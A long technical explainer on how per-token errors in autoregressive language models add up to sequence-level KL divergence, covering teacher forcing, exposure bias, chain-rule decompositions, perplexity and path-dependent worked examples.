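# How errors accumulate in autoregressive generation, and why the total divergence depends on the path

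## Next-token models, and the difference between training and generation

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next piece, or token. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. GPT, Claude and Llama all generate this way. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so an early mistake changes later predictions. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about how much damage this does. Much of the disagreement is easier to follow after separating how these models learn from how they generate text, two processes that look almost identical when written down.

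### Tokens, prefixes and the probability of a sequence

The pieces are tokens, usually whole words or fragments of words. One common way to choose them is byte-pair encoding. As the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture describes it, the method starts with single characters, adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. The examples here use whole words, which doesn't change the mathematics.

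A prefix is the sequence of tokens before the one the model is choosing, including any user prompt. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the prefix "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the model samples "all", the prefix becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the model computes new probabilities for the next token.

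These next-token probabilities fix the probability of a whole sequence. Write $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for a sequence of $T$ tokens and $x_{<t}$ for the prefix before position $t$. Then

$$q(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the model. Take "the cat sat", starting from an empty prefix. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.5, gives "cat" 0.2 after "the", and gives "sat" 0.1 after "the cat". The sequence then has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01.

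This factorization is exact by the rules of probability. It also holds for $p$, the distribution that the data come from, whatever process produced them. Its advantage is that it makes the distribution practical to model. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) puts a typical vocabulary at around 10,000 words and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words. There are 10⁴⁰ possible sentences of just 10 words, too many to store a probability for each. With the factorization, a network only has to output 10,000 numbers at a time, which is easy.

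Real sequences vary in length, so a special token usually marks the end of each one. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) adds padding tokens after that token to make every sequence the same length, so $T$ can stay fixed in the derivations.

### Training uses data prefixes

Training takes sequences from a corpus, treats them as draws from $p$, and adjusts the network's weights to make those sequences more probable under $q$. This is maximum likelihood. In practice the quantity to minimize is the negative logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum:

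$$-\log q(x_1,\dots,x_T) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

For "the cat sat", the three terms are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, which add up to 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Training software often reports the average per token instead. The total is $T$ times that average, and it is easy to forget this factor when converting between the two.

The prefix in each term comes from the data. For example, if the training text begins "the cat", the model might assign probability 0.3 to "car" after "the" and only 0.2 to "cat". Training penalizes the low probability of "cat", then uses "the cat" as the input for the third position, even though the model gave "car" a higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin define teacher forcing as this practice of always supplying the correct history rather than the model's best guess from the previous step. A data prefix is a prefix that comes from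 $p$ in this way.

Training this way has two advantages. Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* illustrates the first with an untrained model that outputs "a" where the text has "Mary". If "a" is fed back in, the model is penalized on every later word for that first mistake, which makes learning slow and unstable. The second advantage, parallelism, matters more at today's scale. The whole text is available in advance, so the computation at each position doesn't depend on the model's output at the previous one. Course slides from Waterloo NLP list this parallelism as the method's advantage.

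Current systems still use teacher forcing. According to Jurafsky and Martin, pretraining on large corpora and the instruction tuning that follows both use this next-token loss on existing text. Only the last stage, alignment to human preferences, uses reinforcement learning or other reward-based methods.

### Generation uses model prefixes

At generation time there is no corpus sequence to copy the history from. The program samples $x_1$ from $q$, appends it, samples $x_2$ from $q(\cdot \mid x_1)$, and continues until the closing token or a length limit. This is a rollout, and the prefixes that arise along the way are model prefixes. Suppose the corpus sequence is "the cat sat", and a rollout happens to draw "the" and then "car":

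| Position to predict | Input in training | Input in generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | (empty) |
| 2 | the | the |
| 3 | the cat | the car |

The training and generation columns use the same weights and the same computation. Only the prefix can differ, and only from the second position on, because the prefix at the first position contains no tokens generated by the model. If there is a prompt, the prefixes can differ only from the second generated token on.

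The difference in the last row is in how often each prefix occurs, not in whether it is correct. "The car" is good English, and the corpus surely contains it. The prefix distribution of a source is the probability of each prefix at step $t$ when sequences come from that source. Training averages the loss over the prefix distribution of $p$, and rollouts follow the prefix distribution of $q$.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes this in terms of imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task from an expert's recorded behaviour. The prefix is the agent's state, the next token is its action, and appending the token produces the next state. The paper uses the same per-step loss to score the model in training and generation, and the two formulas differ only in where the prefixes come from.

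If $q$ matched $p$ exactly at every data prefix, the difference between training and generation would vanish. The first generated token would have the right distribution, so the prefixes at step two would too, and the same argument applies at every later step. Any harm from teacher forcing therefore comes from an imperfect model combined with a change of prefixes, and a useful account has to relate the size of the harm to the size of the model's error.

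Rollouts follow $q$ only if the program draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token, so it produces the same text every time from the same prefix. Most deployed systems also change the probabilities, though less drastically. The definitions that follow assume plain sampling, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

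### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average of $\log p(x) - \log q(x)$ over outcomes $x$ drawn from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The outcomes can be next tokens after a fixed prefix, which gives the per-step KL, or whole sequences, which gives the sequence-level KL.

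The order of the arguments matters a great deal. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, averages over the data. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, averages over the model's own output. Suppose that after "the cat" the data continue with "sat" 80% of the time and "slept" 20% of the time, and never with "flew". Here are two imperfect models of that one step:

| | sat | slept | flew | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
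|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.24 | infinite | 0.3 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.22 | 0.2 |

Model B gives zero probability to "slept", which does occur in the data. The denominator of $p/q$ is then zero, so forward KL is infinite, however rare the missing outcome is. Reverse KL is infinite for Model A, which sometimes generates something that never occurs in the data. A network's output layer, the softmax, exponentiates its scores, so it never returns an exact zero. Zeros appear when a decoding rule removes unlikely tokens.

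Maximum likelihood training minimizes the forward KL divergence. As Cundy and Ermon set out, the average training loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ over whole sequences plus a constant that does not depend on the model. This loss penalizes Model A for giving probability to "flew" only indirectly, because less is left for "sat" and "slept". What Model A does after "the cat flew" does not affect the loss at all, since $p$ never produces that prefix. Cundy and Ermon conclude that behaviour out of distribution is left "essentially undetermined". That is true of the objective, but a little strong as a description of a trained network. The same weights serve every prefix, so something learned from data prefixes will carry over to "the cat flew", and how well it carries over is an empirical question.

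KL divergence is convenient to derive with and awkward to interpret. Total variation distance, the last column of the table, is the reverse. *Refined Pinsker's and reverse Pinsker's inequalities for probability distributions of different dimensions* (2022) gives the usual definition,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \sup_A\,|p(A)-q(A)|,$$

the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event $A$, where an event is any set of outcomes. For Model A the worst event is "the next word is *sat*", with 0.8 against 0.5. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the order of the arguments.

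If $p$ and $q$ are distributions over whole computer programs with a total variation distance of 0.05, the share of programs that compile differs by at most five percentage points between them. The same bound holds for the share that contain a security hole or have any other property.

Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

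For Model A, the bound is 0.34 and the true distance is 0.3. Because total variation is symmetric, we can put either the forward or the reverse KL under the square root and keep the smaller result. Total variation does not give an upper bound on KL in general. For example, Model B is closer to the data than Model A in total variation, but its forward KL is infinite.

The inequality makes guarantees about long texts hard to obtain. Guaranteeing the five-point margin for programs requires a KL of at most 0.005 nats over the *entire* program. Once KL reaches 2 nats, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the bound gives no information, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. For that range, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which stays below 1 for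 any finite KL but already allows a distance of 0.93 at 2 nats.

### Where the worry came from

The name "teacher forcing" goes back to *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989). Recurrent networks, the predecessors of today's transformers, carry an internal state from one step to the next. In the passage that Machine Learning Mastery reproduces, Williams and Zipser describe replacing a unit's actual output with a "teacher signal" in later computation. They named the technique but did not claim to have invented it, and remarked that people already used it frequently.

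Concern about the mismatch developed in neighbouring fields. Ranzato and colleagues credit Daumé and colleagues, in 2009, with first advocating that a model should use its own predictions during training. Daumé and colleagues were working on structured prediction, where a program builds an output such as a parse tree through a series of decisions.

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) argued that a mistake early in neural text generation "can be quickly amplified", because it is fed back as input and may put the network in a state that never came up in training. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. Later that year, Ranzato and colleagues named the problem exposure bias, because the model is "only exposed to the training data distribution, instead of its own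 predictions".

They also complained in the same paper that training scores one word at a time, whereas evaluation used measures of the finished text, such as BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. This mismatch of objectives would remain even if training and generation used identical prefixes, though readers sometimes treat it as part of the first complaint. Their method addressed both complaints at once, so its better scores don't show how much exposure bias alone had hurt performance. Arora and colleagues make a broader criticism that the papers offering remedies showed improvements on tasks without showing that those improvements came from reducing exposure bias.

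The definition describes a difference between the training and generation procedures, and that difference certainly exists. But the definition doesn't establish whether errors then "quickly accumulate", as Ranzato and colleagues expected. Assessing that claim requires knowing how the per-step errors add up to a divergence between whole sequences, which a chain rule for KL divergence gives exactly.

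The sum depends on which prefixes the sequence visits, as the earlier example of "the car" shows. Suppose the data and the model both begin with "the" half the time, but "car" comes next 3% of the time in the data and 30% of the time in the model's output. "The car" then makes up 1.5% of data prefixes at the third step and 15% of model prefixes. If the model predicts poorly after "the car", those errors count ten times as heavily in rollouts as they did in the training loss.

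## How the divergence between sequences splits into per-step errors

A sequence-level KL divergence is an average over whole texts, and there are far too many texts to list. A chain rule rewrites it exactly as a sum with one term per token, where each term is an average of per-step KLs over prefixes. The rule is old, and *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) takes it from Cover and Thomas's textbook on information theory. The proof only requires factoring the sequence probabilities and rearranging.

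### The forward direction

Start from the definition, with $x$ standing for a whole sequence of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{x} p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Both $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are products of next-token probabilities, so their ratio is a product of next-token ratios. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$=\sum_{x} p(x)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

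Both sums are finite, so we can swap their order:

$$=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{x} p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

Now look at a single step $t$. The log ratio there depends only on the first $t$ tokens, and many sequences share those tokens. If we add up the probabilities of all the sequences that begin "the cat sat", whatever comes afterwards, we get the probability that a data sequence begins "the cat sat". That equals the probability of the prefix "the cat" times the probability of "sat" after it. The later tokens drop out:

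$$=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{x_{<t}} p(x_{<t})\sum_{x_t} p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\log\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

The innermost sum is the per-step KL at one prefix. The sum around it averages over data prefixes. Writing $\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}$ for that average gives the result:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

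Seddik and Fard (2026), in *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems*, go through the same steps in a similar order. The steps don't depend on the network's architecture or training. Adding a prompt changes little, since we can hold it fixed throughout and then average the result over prompts.

Per-step KLs are never negative, so an error at one prefix cannot cancel an error at another. This holds only after averaging over the next token, because the log ratio for a particular text is negative when $q$ gives that text more probability than $p$ does.

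### The reverse direction

For the reverse KL, exchange $p$ and $q$ everywhere:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)&=\sum_{x} q(x)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\\
&=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{x_{<t}} q(x_{<t})\sum_{x_t} q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\log\frac{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\\
&=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].
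\end{aligned}$$

The exchange reverses the direction of each per-step KL and replaces data prefixes with model prefixes. Both changes follow from the weight $q(x)$ in the first line, which later splits into the probability of a prefix and the probability of a next token. In the chain rule, prefixes are sampled from the first argument of the divergence (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*).

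If the per-step KL after "the car" in the earlier example is 1 nat in both directions, that prefix adds 0.015 nats to the forward total and 0.15 to the reverse total.

The last line of the derivation also helps us estimate the reverse KL. We could generate rollouts and add up the log ratios of the sampled tokens. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) replaces each log ratio with the exact per-step KL, computed over the entire vocabulary at the same prefix. The expected value stays the same, and the estimate is less noisy because only the prefixes are still random.

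### Four ways to pair prefixes with a KL direction

At any single prefix we can compute either per-step KL, wherever the prefix came from. So there are four possible sums, and the chain rule accounts for two of them. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, lay out the grid for distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. With the teacher as $p$ and the student as $q$, it looks like this:

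| | Data prefixes | Model prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward per-step KL** | Forward sequence-level KL | Crossed objective |
| **Reverse per-step KL** | Crossed objective | Reverse sequence-level KL |

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, prove the two matched cases and note that the crossed pairings do not, in general, equal either sequence-level KL. To get from whole sequences to single steps, we used the fact that the probability of a prefix times the probability of the next token is the probability of the longer prefix. This holds only if both probabilities come from the same source, and in the crossed pairings they do not.

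Suppose we compute reverse per-step KLs on prefixes drawn from the data. At step 3 the prefix might be "the cat", and the model might generate "flew" as the next word. At step 4 the prefix again comes entirely from the data, say "the cat sat", so "flew" is discarded. Each term is a KL divergence between a distribution over text whose last token alone comes from the model and a distribution over text that comes entirely from the data. But the model's tokens never become part of a later prefix, so the terms do not sum to a divergence between two distributions over whole sequences.

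A crossed objective can still be sensible to minimize, and some distillation methods minimize one. All four sums reach zero only when $q$ and $p$ are the same distribution over sequences. They differ in how they weight the model's errors.

A crossed objective can arise by accident. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. If $p$ is the reference and $q$ is the trained model, the intended penalty is the reverse sequence-level KL. A popular implementation estimates this KL from sampled tokens and then differentiates the estimate. Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the expected gradient is instead the gradient of the *forward* per-step KLs, at prefixes from the trained model's own rollouts. This is not even a partial gradient of either sequence-level KL.

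### A worked example with two tokens

A small example shows how far apart the four sums can be. The vocabulary has two tokens, G for good and B for bad, and each token depends only on the one before it. Generation starts after a G and runs for 100 steps.

| Previous token | Data: probability of B | Model: probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the data, B is rare and is usually followed by G. The model generates a B after a G ten times as often as it occurs there, and after a B it generates another B nine times out of ten.

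By step 100 there are $2^{99}$ possible prefixes, but only their last token matters here. Prefixes with the same last token have the same per-step KL, so we can add their probabilities. Arnon and colleagues prove the corresponding form of the chain rule for Markov chains, which are sequences where each token's distribution depends only on the previous token. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) similarly groups prefixes by the state they reach when the data come from an automaton. A neural network's prediction may still vary within such a group, in which case we also need to average the per-step KL within the group.

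The forward per-step KL after a G is

$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{0.01}+0.999\,\log\frac{0.999}{0.99}=-0.00230+0.00904=0.00674,$$

and the reverse one is

$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{0.001}+0.99\,\log\frac{0.99}{0.999}=0.02303-0.00896=0.01407.$$

After a B, the data distribution assigns probability 0.1 to B and 0.9 to G, while the model assigns 0.9 to B and 0.1 to G. The KL divergence for this step is therefore $0.8\log 9=1.758$ nats in both directions. A step after a B adds 261 times as much to the total divergence as a step after a G in the forward direction, and 125 times as much in the reverse direction.

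What remains is to count the steps of each kind. Let $b_t$ be the probability that token $t$ is a B, with $b_0=0$ because generation starts after a G. Under the data distribution,

$$b_t=0.001\,(1-b_{t-1})+0.1\,b_{t-1}=0.001+0.099\,b_{t-1},$$

which has the solution

$$b_t=\frac{0.001}{0.901}\left(1-0.099^t\right).$$

The 100 steps follow tokens 0 to 99, so the expected number of steps taken after a B is $b_0+b_1+\dots+b_{99}=0.110$. For the model, the same calculation gives $b_t=0.01+0.89\,b_{t-1}$, with the solution

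$$b_t=\frac{0.01}{0.11}\left(1-0.89^t\right),$$

and the expected number is 8.26. The model takes about 75 times as many steps after a B, partly because it starts more runs of B and partly because each run lasts longer: 10 tokens on average if nothing cuts it short, against 1.1 in the data.

Multiplying the counts by the per-step KLs gives all four totals, in nats:

| Prefixes | Per-step KL | Steps after G | Steps after B | Total |
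|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Forward | 99.89 × 0.00674 = 0.67 | 0.110 × 1.758 = 0.19 | **0.87** |
| Model | Reverse | 91.74 × 0.01407 = 1.29 | 8.26 × 1.758 = 14.53 | **15.8** |
| Model | Forward | 91.74 × 0.00674 = 0.62 | 8.26 × 1.758 = 14.53 | **15.1** |
| Data | Reverse | 99.89 × 0.01407 = 1.41 | 0.110 × 1.758 = 0.19 | **1.6** |

The top two rows are the sequence-level KLs, and the bottom two are the crossed objectives. Most of the difference between 0.87 and 15.8 comes from the prefixes. If we keep the forward per-step KL and change only the prefix source, the total rises from 0.87 to 15.1. If we keep the data prefixes and change only the KL direction, it rises to 1.6.

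15.1 and 15.8 are close only because the numbers chosen for this example make the per-step KL after a B the same in both directions. If the model's probability of a second B is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the reverse sequence-level KL becomes 64 nats and the forward per-step KLs on model prefixes add up to 109 nats.

Seddik and Fard give an upper bound on how much the choice of prefixes can matter. If the log ratio of the two next-token probabilities is at most $c$ in absolute value, changing the prefix source changes the average per-step KL by at most $c$ times the total variation distance between the two sources' sequences. In the example, $c$ is $\log 10=2.3$. About 63% of rollouts contain at least one B, compared with only 9.5% of data sequences, so the total variation distance is at least 0.54. The bound therefore allows a change of at least 124 nats over 100 steps, but the forward sum actually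 changed by 14.3. The distance would have to be under 0.0044 for the bound to be below 1 nat. The bound is therefore reassuring when the two sources are already almost identical, but of little use for a model that gets stuck.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity, the usual score for a language model, is the exponential of its average loss per token on held-out text, meaning text that was not in the training set. That text comes from the data, so it supplies both the prefixes and the next tokens. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, write out the decomposition:

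$$\log(\text{perplexity})=\frac{1}{T}\Big(H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big).$$

This is the earlier relation between average loss and forward KL, where the constant $H(p)$ is the entropy of the data, the loss that remains even for a perfect model because text is not fully predictable. If two models use the same tokens and the same test text, the difference in their log perplexities is the difference in their forward sequence-level KLs divided by the length. By the chain rule, the difference in sequence-level KL is the difference in the sums of forward per-step KLs on data prefixes, so the comparison does not involve the other three sums.

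In the G/B example the data entropy is 0.83 nats over 100 tokens. A perfect model has a perplexity of 1.008 and our model has 1.017. Now compare a different model, which writes a B after a G with probability 0.02, twice as often as before, but matches the data exactly after a B:

| Model | Held-out perplexity | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets stuck after a B | 1.017 | 0.87 | 15.8 |
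| More first errors, normal recovery | 1.025 | 1.62 | 4.0 |

The model that gets stuck has the lower perplexity. Franca and Tong write that a lower score "unambiguously indicates closer agreement" with the data distribution, which is right for the forward KL. But the same model has the higher reverse KL, which is averaged over the text that each model generates.

Measuring perplexity on generated text instead has its own problem, because a generator can improve its score simply by producing less varied text. Researchers use this measure for diffusion language models, which revise many positions in parallel and for which the exact probability of a given text is usually impractical to compute. They generate samples and compute their perplexity under a separate, fixed model. The average loss is then the generator's entropy plus the KL from the generator to the scoring model. The entropy term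 is no longer constant, and it falls as the text becomes less varied.

Franca and Tong demonstrated this with a generator that cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web-text corpus and produces the same nonsense every time. It scored 19.6, slightly better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. Real text from the corpus scored 17.1. The G/B example allows an even simpler cheat, a generator that always writes G. Its perplexity under $p$ is 1.001, compared with 1.008 for samples from $p$ itself.

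### Sequences of different lengths

The derivation also covers texts of different lengths if we pad them after the end token. Both $p$ and $q$ assign the padding token probability 1 once a text has ended, so every padded position has a log ratio of zero.

*Latent Memory Palace* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot control, extends the sum to sequences with no maximum length. It assumes that sequences from both distributions eventually end and that the total KL is finite. Each step then contributes the probability that the sequence is still running, multiplied by the average per-step KL over the prefixes that are still running. Leaving out that probability would be a mistake. *EPIC* (2026), a method for limiting how far a model moves in one reinforcement-learning update, makes the same point about its prefix distributions, which include finished responses.

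The model also predicts when to stop, and errors in that prediction add to the total divergence. Suppose the data end with probability 0.01 at every step and the model ends with probability 0.005, and both assign the same probabilities to the next token if the text continues. The forward per-step KL is 0.0019 nats and the reverse is 0.0015. Data sequences average 100 tokens and rollouts average 200, so the forward total is 0.19 nats and the reverse total is 0.31. The reverse total is larger despite the smaller per-step KL because rollouts have twice as many steps.

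Training code often divides the loss on each sequence by that sequence's length before averaging. When all sequences have the same length $T$, this only rescales the total by $1/T$. When lengths vary, it gives errors in longer sequences less weight, and the result is generally no longer a constant multiple of the sequence-level KL, as Piskorz and colleagues point out about their own training loss.

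For example, suppose half the prompts call for 10-token answers and half for 1,000-token answers. One model has a KL of 0.01 nats at every step of the short answers and zero on the long ones, and a second model has the reverse. The length-averaged loss is 0.005 for both, but the sequence-level KL, averaged over prompts, is 0.05 nats for the first model and 5 nats for the second.

Dividing the total loss on a corpus by the total number of tokens avoids this problem, because the lengths come from the data and the divisor is the same for every model. This division is still unreliable for comparing models on rollouts, because the average length of a rollout depends on the model.

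### When a term is infinite

A zero probability can make a per-step KL infinite, as with Models A and B earlier. One such term makes the whole sum infinite if its prefix has positive probability under the chosen source. The chain rule still holds, with infinity on both sides. Prefixes with zero probability under that source contribute nothing, however bad the predictions after them are. Arnon and colleagues state both conventions. When they estimate a distribution by counting samples, they add one to every count so that no outcome gets zero probability.

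In the G/B example, suppose the model never writes a B after a G and keeps its old probabilities after a B. The forward KL is now infinite, because the data sometimes contain a B where the model gives it zero probability. The forward per-step KLs on model prefixes also have an infinite sum, for the same reason. The reverse KL is only 0.10 nats. The model never reaches a B, so its tendency to repeat one adds nothing, and the whole 0.10 comes from the small probability of a B after a G in the data. The reverse per-step KLs on data prefixes add up to 0.29 nats, because the data occasionally reach a B, and the model's tendency to repeat it then adds to the sum.

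If we return to the original model but assume that the *data* never contain a B, the reverse KL is infinite because the model sometimes writes one. The forward KL is 1.0 nats whether the model returns to G immediately after its first B or writes B for the rest of the sequence.

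## Why the total depends on which path is taken

The reverse total of 15.8 nats in the G/B example is an average, and individual rollouts differ widely from it. Some never reach a B, while others repeat it for dozens of steps. To find what a single rollout contributes, we need a version of the chain rule for one sequence.

### Splitting the log-ratio of one sequence

For a sequence $x$ that the model generated, $\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ is a sum of next-token log-ratios:

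$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t,\qquad \ell_t=\log\frac{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

Each $\ell_t$ depends on the prefix and on the token that the program happened to draw there. Averaging $\ell_t$ over the tokens it could have drawn gives the reverse per-step KL at that prefix, which we can write as $D_t$. It depends on the prefix alone. Adding and subtracting $D_t$ splits the log-ratio in two:

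$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t}_{\text{path sum}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\ell_t-D_t)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

At any prefix, the noise $\ell_t-D_t$ averages to zero over the next token. Its running total is therefore a martingale, a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. The total starts at zero, so its average over rollouts is zero at every length. By definition, the left-hand side averages to the reverse sequence-level KL over rollouts, so the path sums do too.

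This is an instance of Doob's decomposition, a standard result in probability theory that separates a process into a martingale and a predictable part. The predictable part's value at each step depends only on the history before that step (Balsubramani, 2026, *Information on trajectories*). *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) proves that, for binary sequences, the predictable part increases at each step by the KL divergence. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same decomposition to analyse evidence from repeated queries to language models, where the predictable part is the average information from each query.

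The noise averages to zero only over sequences sampled from $q$. In the G/B example, $\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ averages −0.87 over data sequences, which is the negative of the forward KL. The path sum averages 1.6 over the same sequences, and this average is one of the crossed objectives. The remainder therefore averages about −2.5, so it isn't just noise on these sequences.

### Three paths through the G/B example

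Here are three sequences of 100 tokens that the original model could generate, with all values in nats:

| Sequence | Steps after B | Path sum | Noise | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only G | 0 | 1.41 | −2.31 | −0.90 |
| One run of 20 B's, then G again | 20 | 36.28 | 4.86 | 41.14 |
| 20 separate B's, each followed by G | 20 | 36.28 | −34.72 | 1.56 |

A path of only G has 100 steps at 0.01407 nats each, for a total of about 1.4 nats. If 20 of the 100 steps come after a B, the total is 80 × 0.01407 + 20 × 1.758, or about 36.3 nats.

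Both sequences containing B's have the same path sum because they visit the same number of prefixes of each kind. Their log-ratios are nearly 40 nats apart because the model draws different tokens at those prefixes. When the B's are separate, the model is ten times as likely as the data to write each B but only a ninth as likely to return to G immediately afterwards, so the two factors almost cancel. In the long run of B's, the model repeatedly follows a B with another B, which is nine times as likely under $q$ as under $p$.

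Of all rollouts, 37% never take a step after a B, and each of these has a path sum of 1.4 nats. The other 63% average 24 nats. The maximum is 174 nats, for a rollout made up entirely of Bs. The path sum has a standard deviation of about 19 nats, compared with only 4.4 for the noise, so most of the variation comes from which prefixes a rollout visits.

The path sum also gives a less noisy estimate of the reverse KL mentioned earlier than the log-ratio does. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) compared the two in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, using a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning to write positive film reviews. Both estimates averaged 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the log-ratio and 0.11 for the path sum.

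They also claimed to prove that the path sum never has the larger variance, but *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives a counterexample. The following pair of distributions reproduces its numbers. The model begins with "the" or "a" equally often, while the data begin with "the" 25% of the time and "a" 75% of the time. After "the", the model matches the data exactly. After "a", the model always writes "cat", which has probability 1/3 in the data. The log-ratio is $\log 2=0.69$ for every rollout, so its variance is zero. The path sum does vary, because it is 0.14 after "the" and 1.24 after "a". Exact per-step KLs usually make an estimate less noisy, as they did for GPT-2, but they can also make it noisier.

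### Correcting one prediction at a time

Suppose we correct only one number in the G/B model, the probability of a second B after a B, from 0.9 to 0.1. For comparison, we can instead correct only the probability of a first B, from 0.01 to 0.001.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 15.8 |
| Correct after a B | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Correct after a G | 0.19 | 1.6 |

Correcting the model's predictions after a G removes about 90% of the reverse total, and so does correcting those after a B. The first correction lowers the forward total by 0.7 nats. The second lowers it by only 0.2, although it improves the rollouts slightly more. The training loss gives little weight to predictions after a B because only about one data prefix in 900 ends in a B.

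Behaviour at prefixes that are rare in the data can dominate the rollout total. This happens only if the model reaches those prefixes much more often than they occur in the data and predicts badly after them. The original model does both. If either fault is missing, the reverse total stays below 2 nats.

The two corrections also lower the total in different ways. If we correct the model after a G but evaluate it on the old rollouts, the total falls only from 15.8 to 14.5 nats, because those rollouts still contain all their B's. If we also generate new rollouts, the total falls to 1.6, because they reach a B much less often. Over 90% of the reduction therefore comes from changing which prefixes occur. Correcting the model after a B instead lowers the total to 1.3 on the old rollouts. The total is slightly higher on new rollouts, at 1.4, because they spend more steps after a G.

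This matters for training on rollouts, where a program can compute per-step KLs at the prefixes in a fixed batch and adjust the model to reduce them. Tang and Munos point out that such token-level losses ignore how an early token affects the divergence at later steps, so they give at best a partial derivative of the sequence-level KL. In the G/B example, the missing part accounts for most of the benefit of preventing the first B.

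### What does not depend on the path

For a given $p$ and $q$, each sequence-level KL is one number that doesn't depend on which rollout we look at or the order in which we compare the tokens. The chain rule also works from right to left. We first compare the distributions of the last token, then those of the token before it given the last one, and so on.

For the first two tokens of the original G/B example, the reverse KL splits as follows, in thousandths of a nat:

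| Order | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 14.07 | 31.50 | 45.57 |
| Right to left | 36.12 | 9.45 | 45.57 |

The first term is small when we go from left to right, because the model has had only one chance to write a B, but when we go from right to left it already includes B's that the model repeated. A position's contribution to the total is therefore meaningful only once we fix the order. Left to right is the natural choice for language models because they generate in that order. A network trained to write from right to left would learn a different $q$, and its sequence-level KL would usually differ too.

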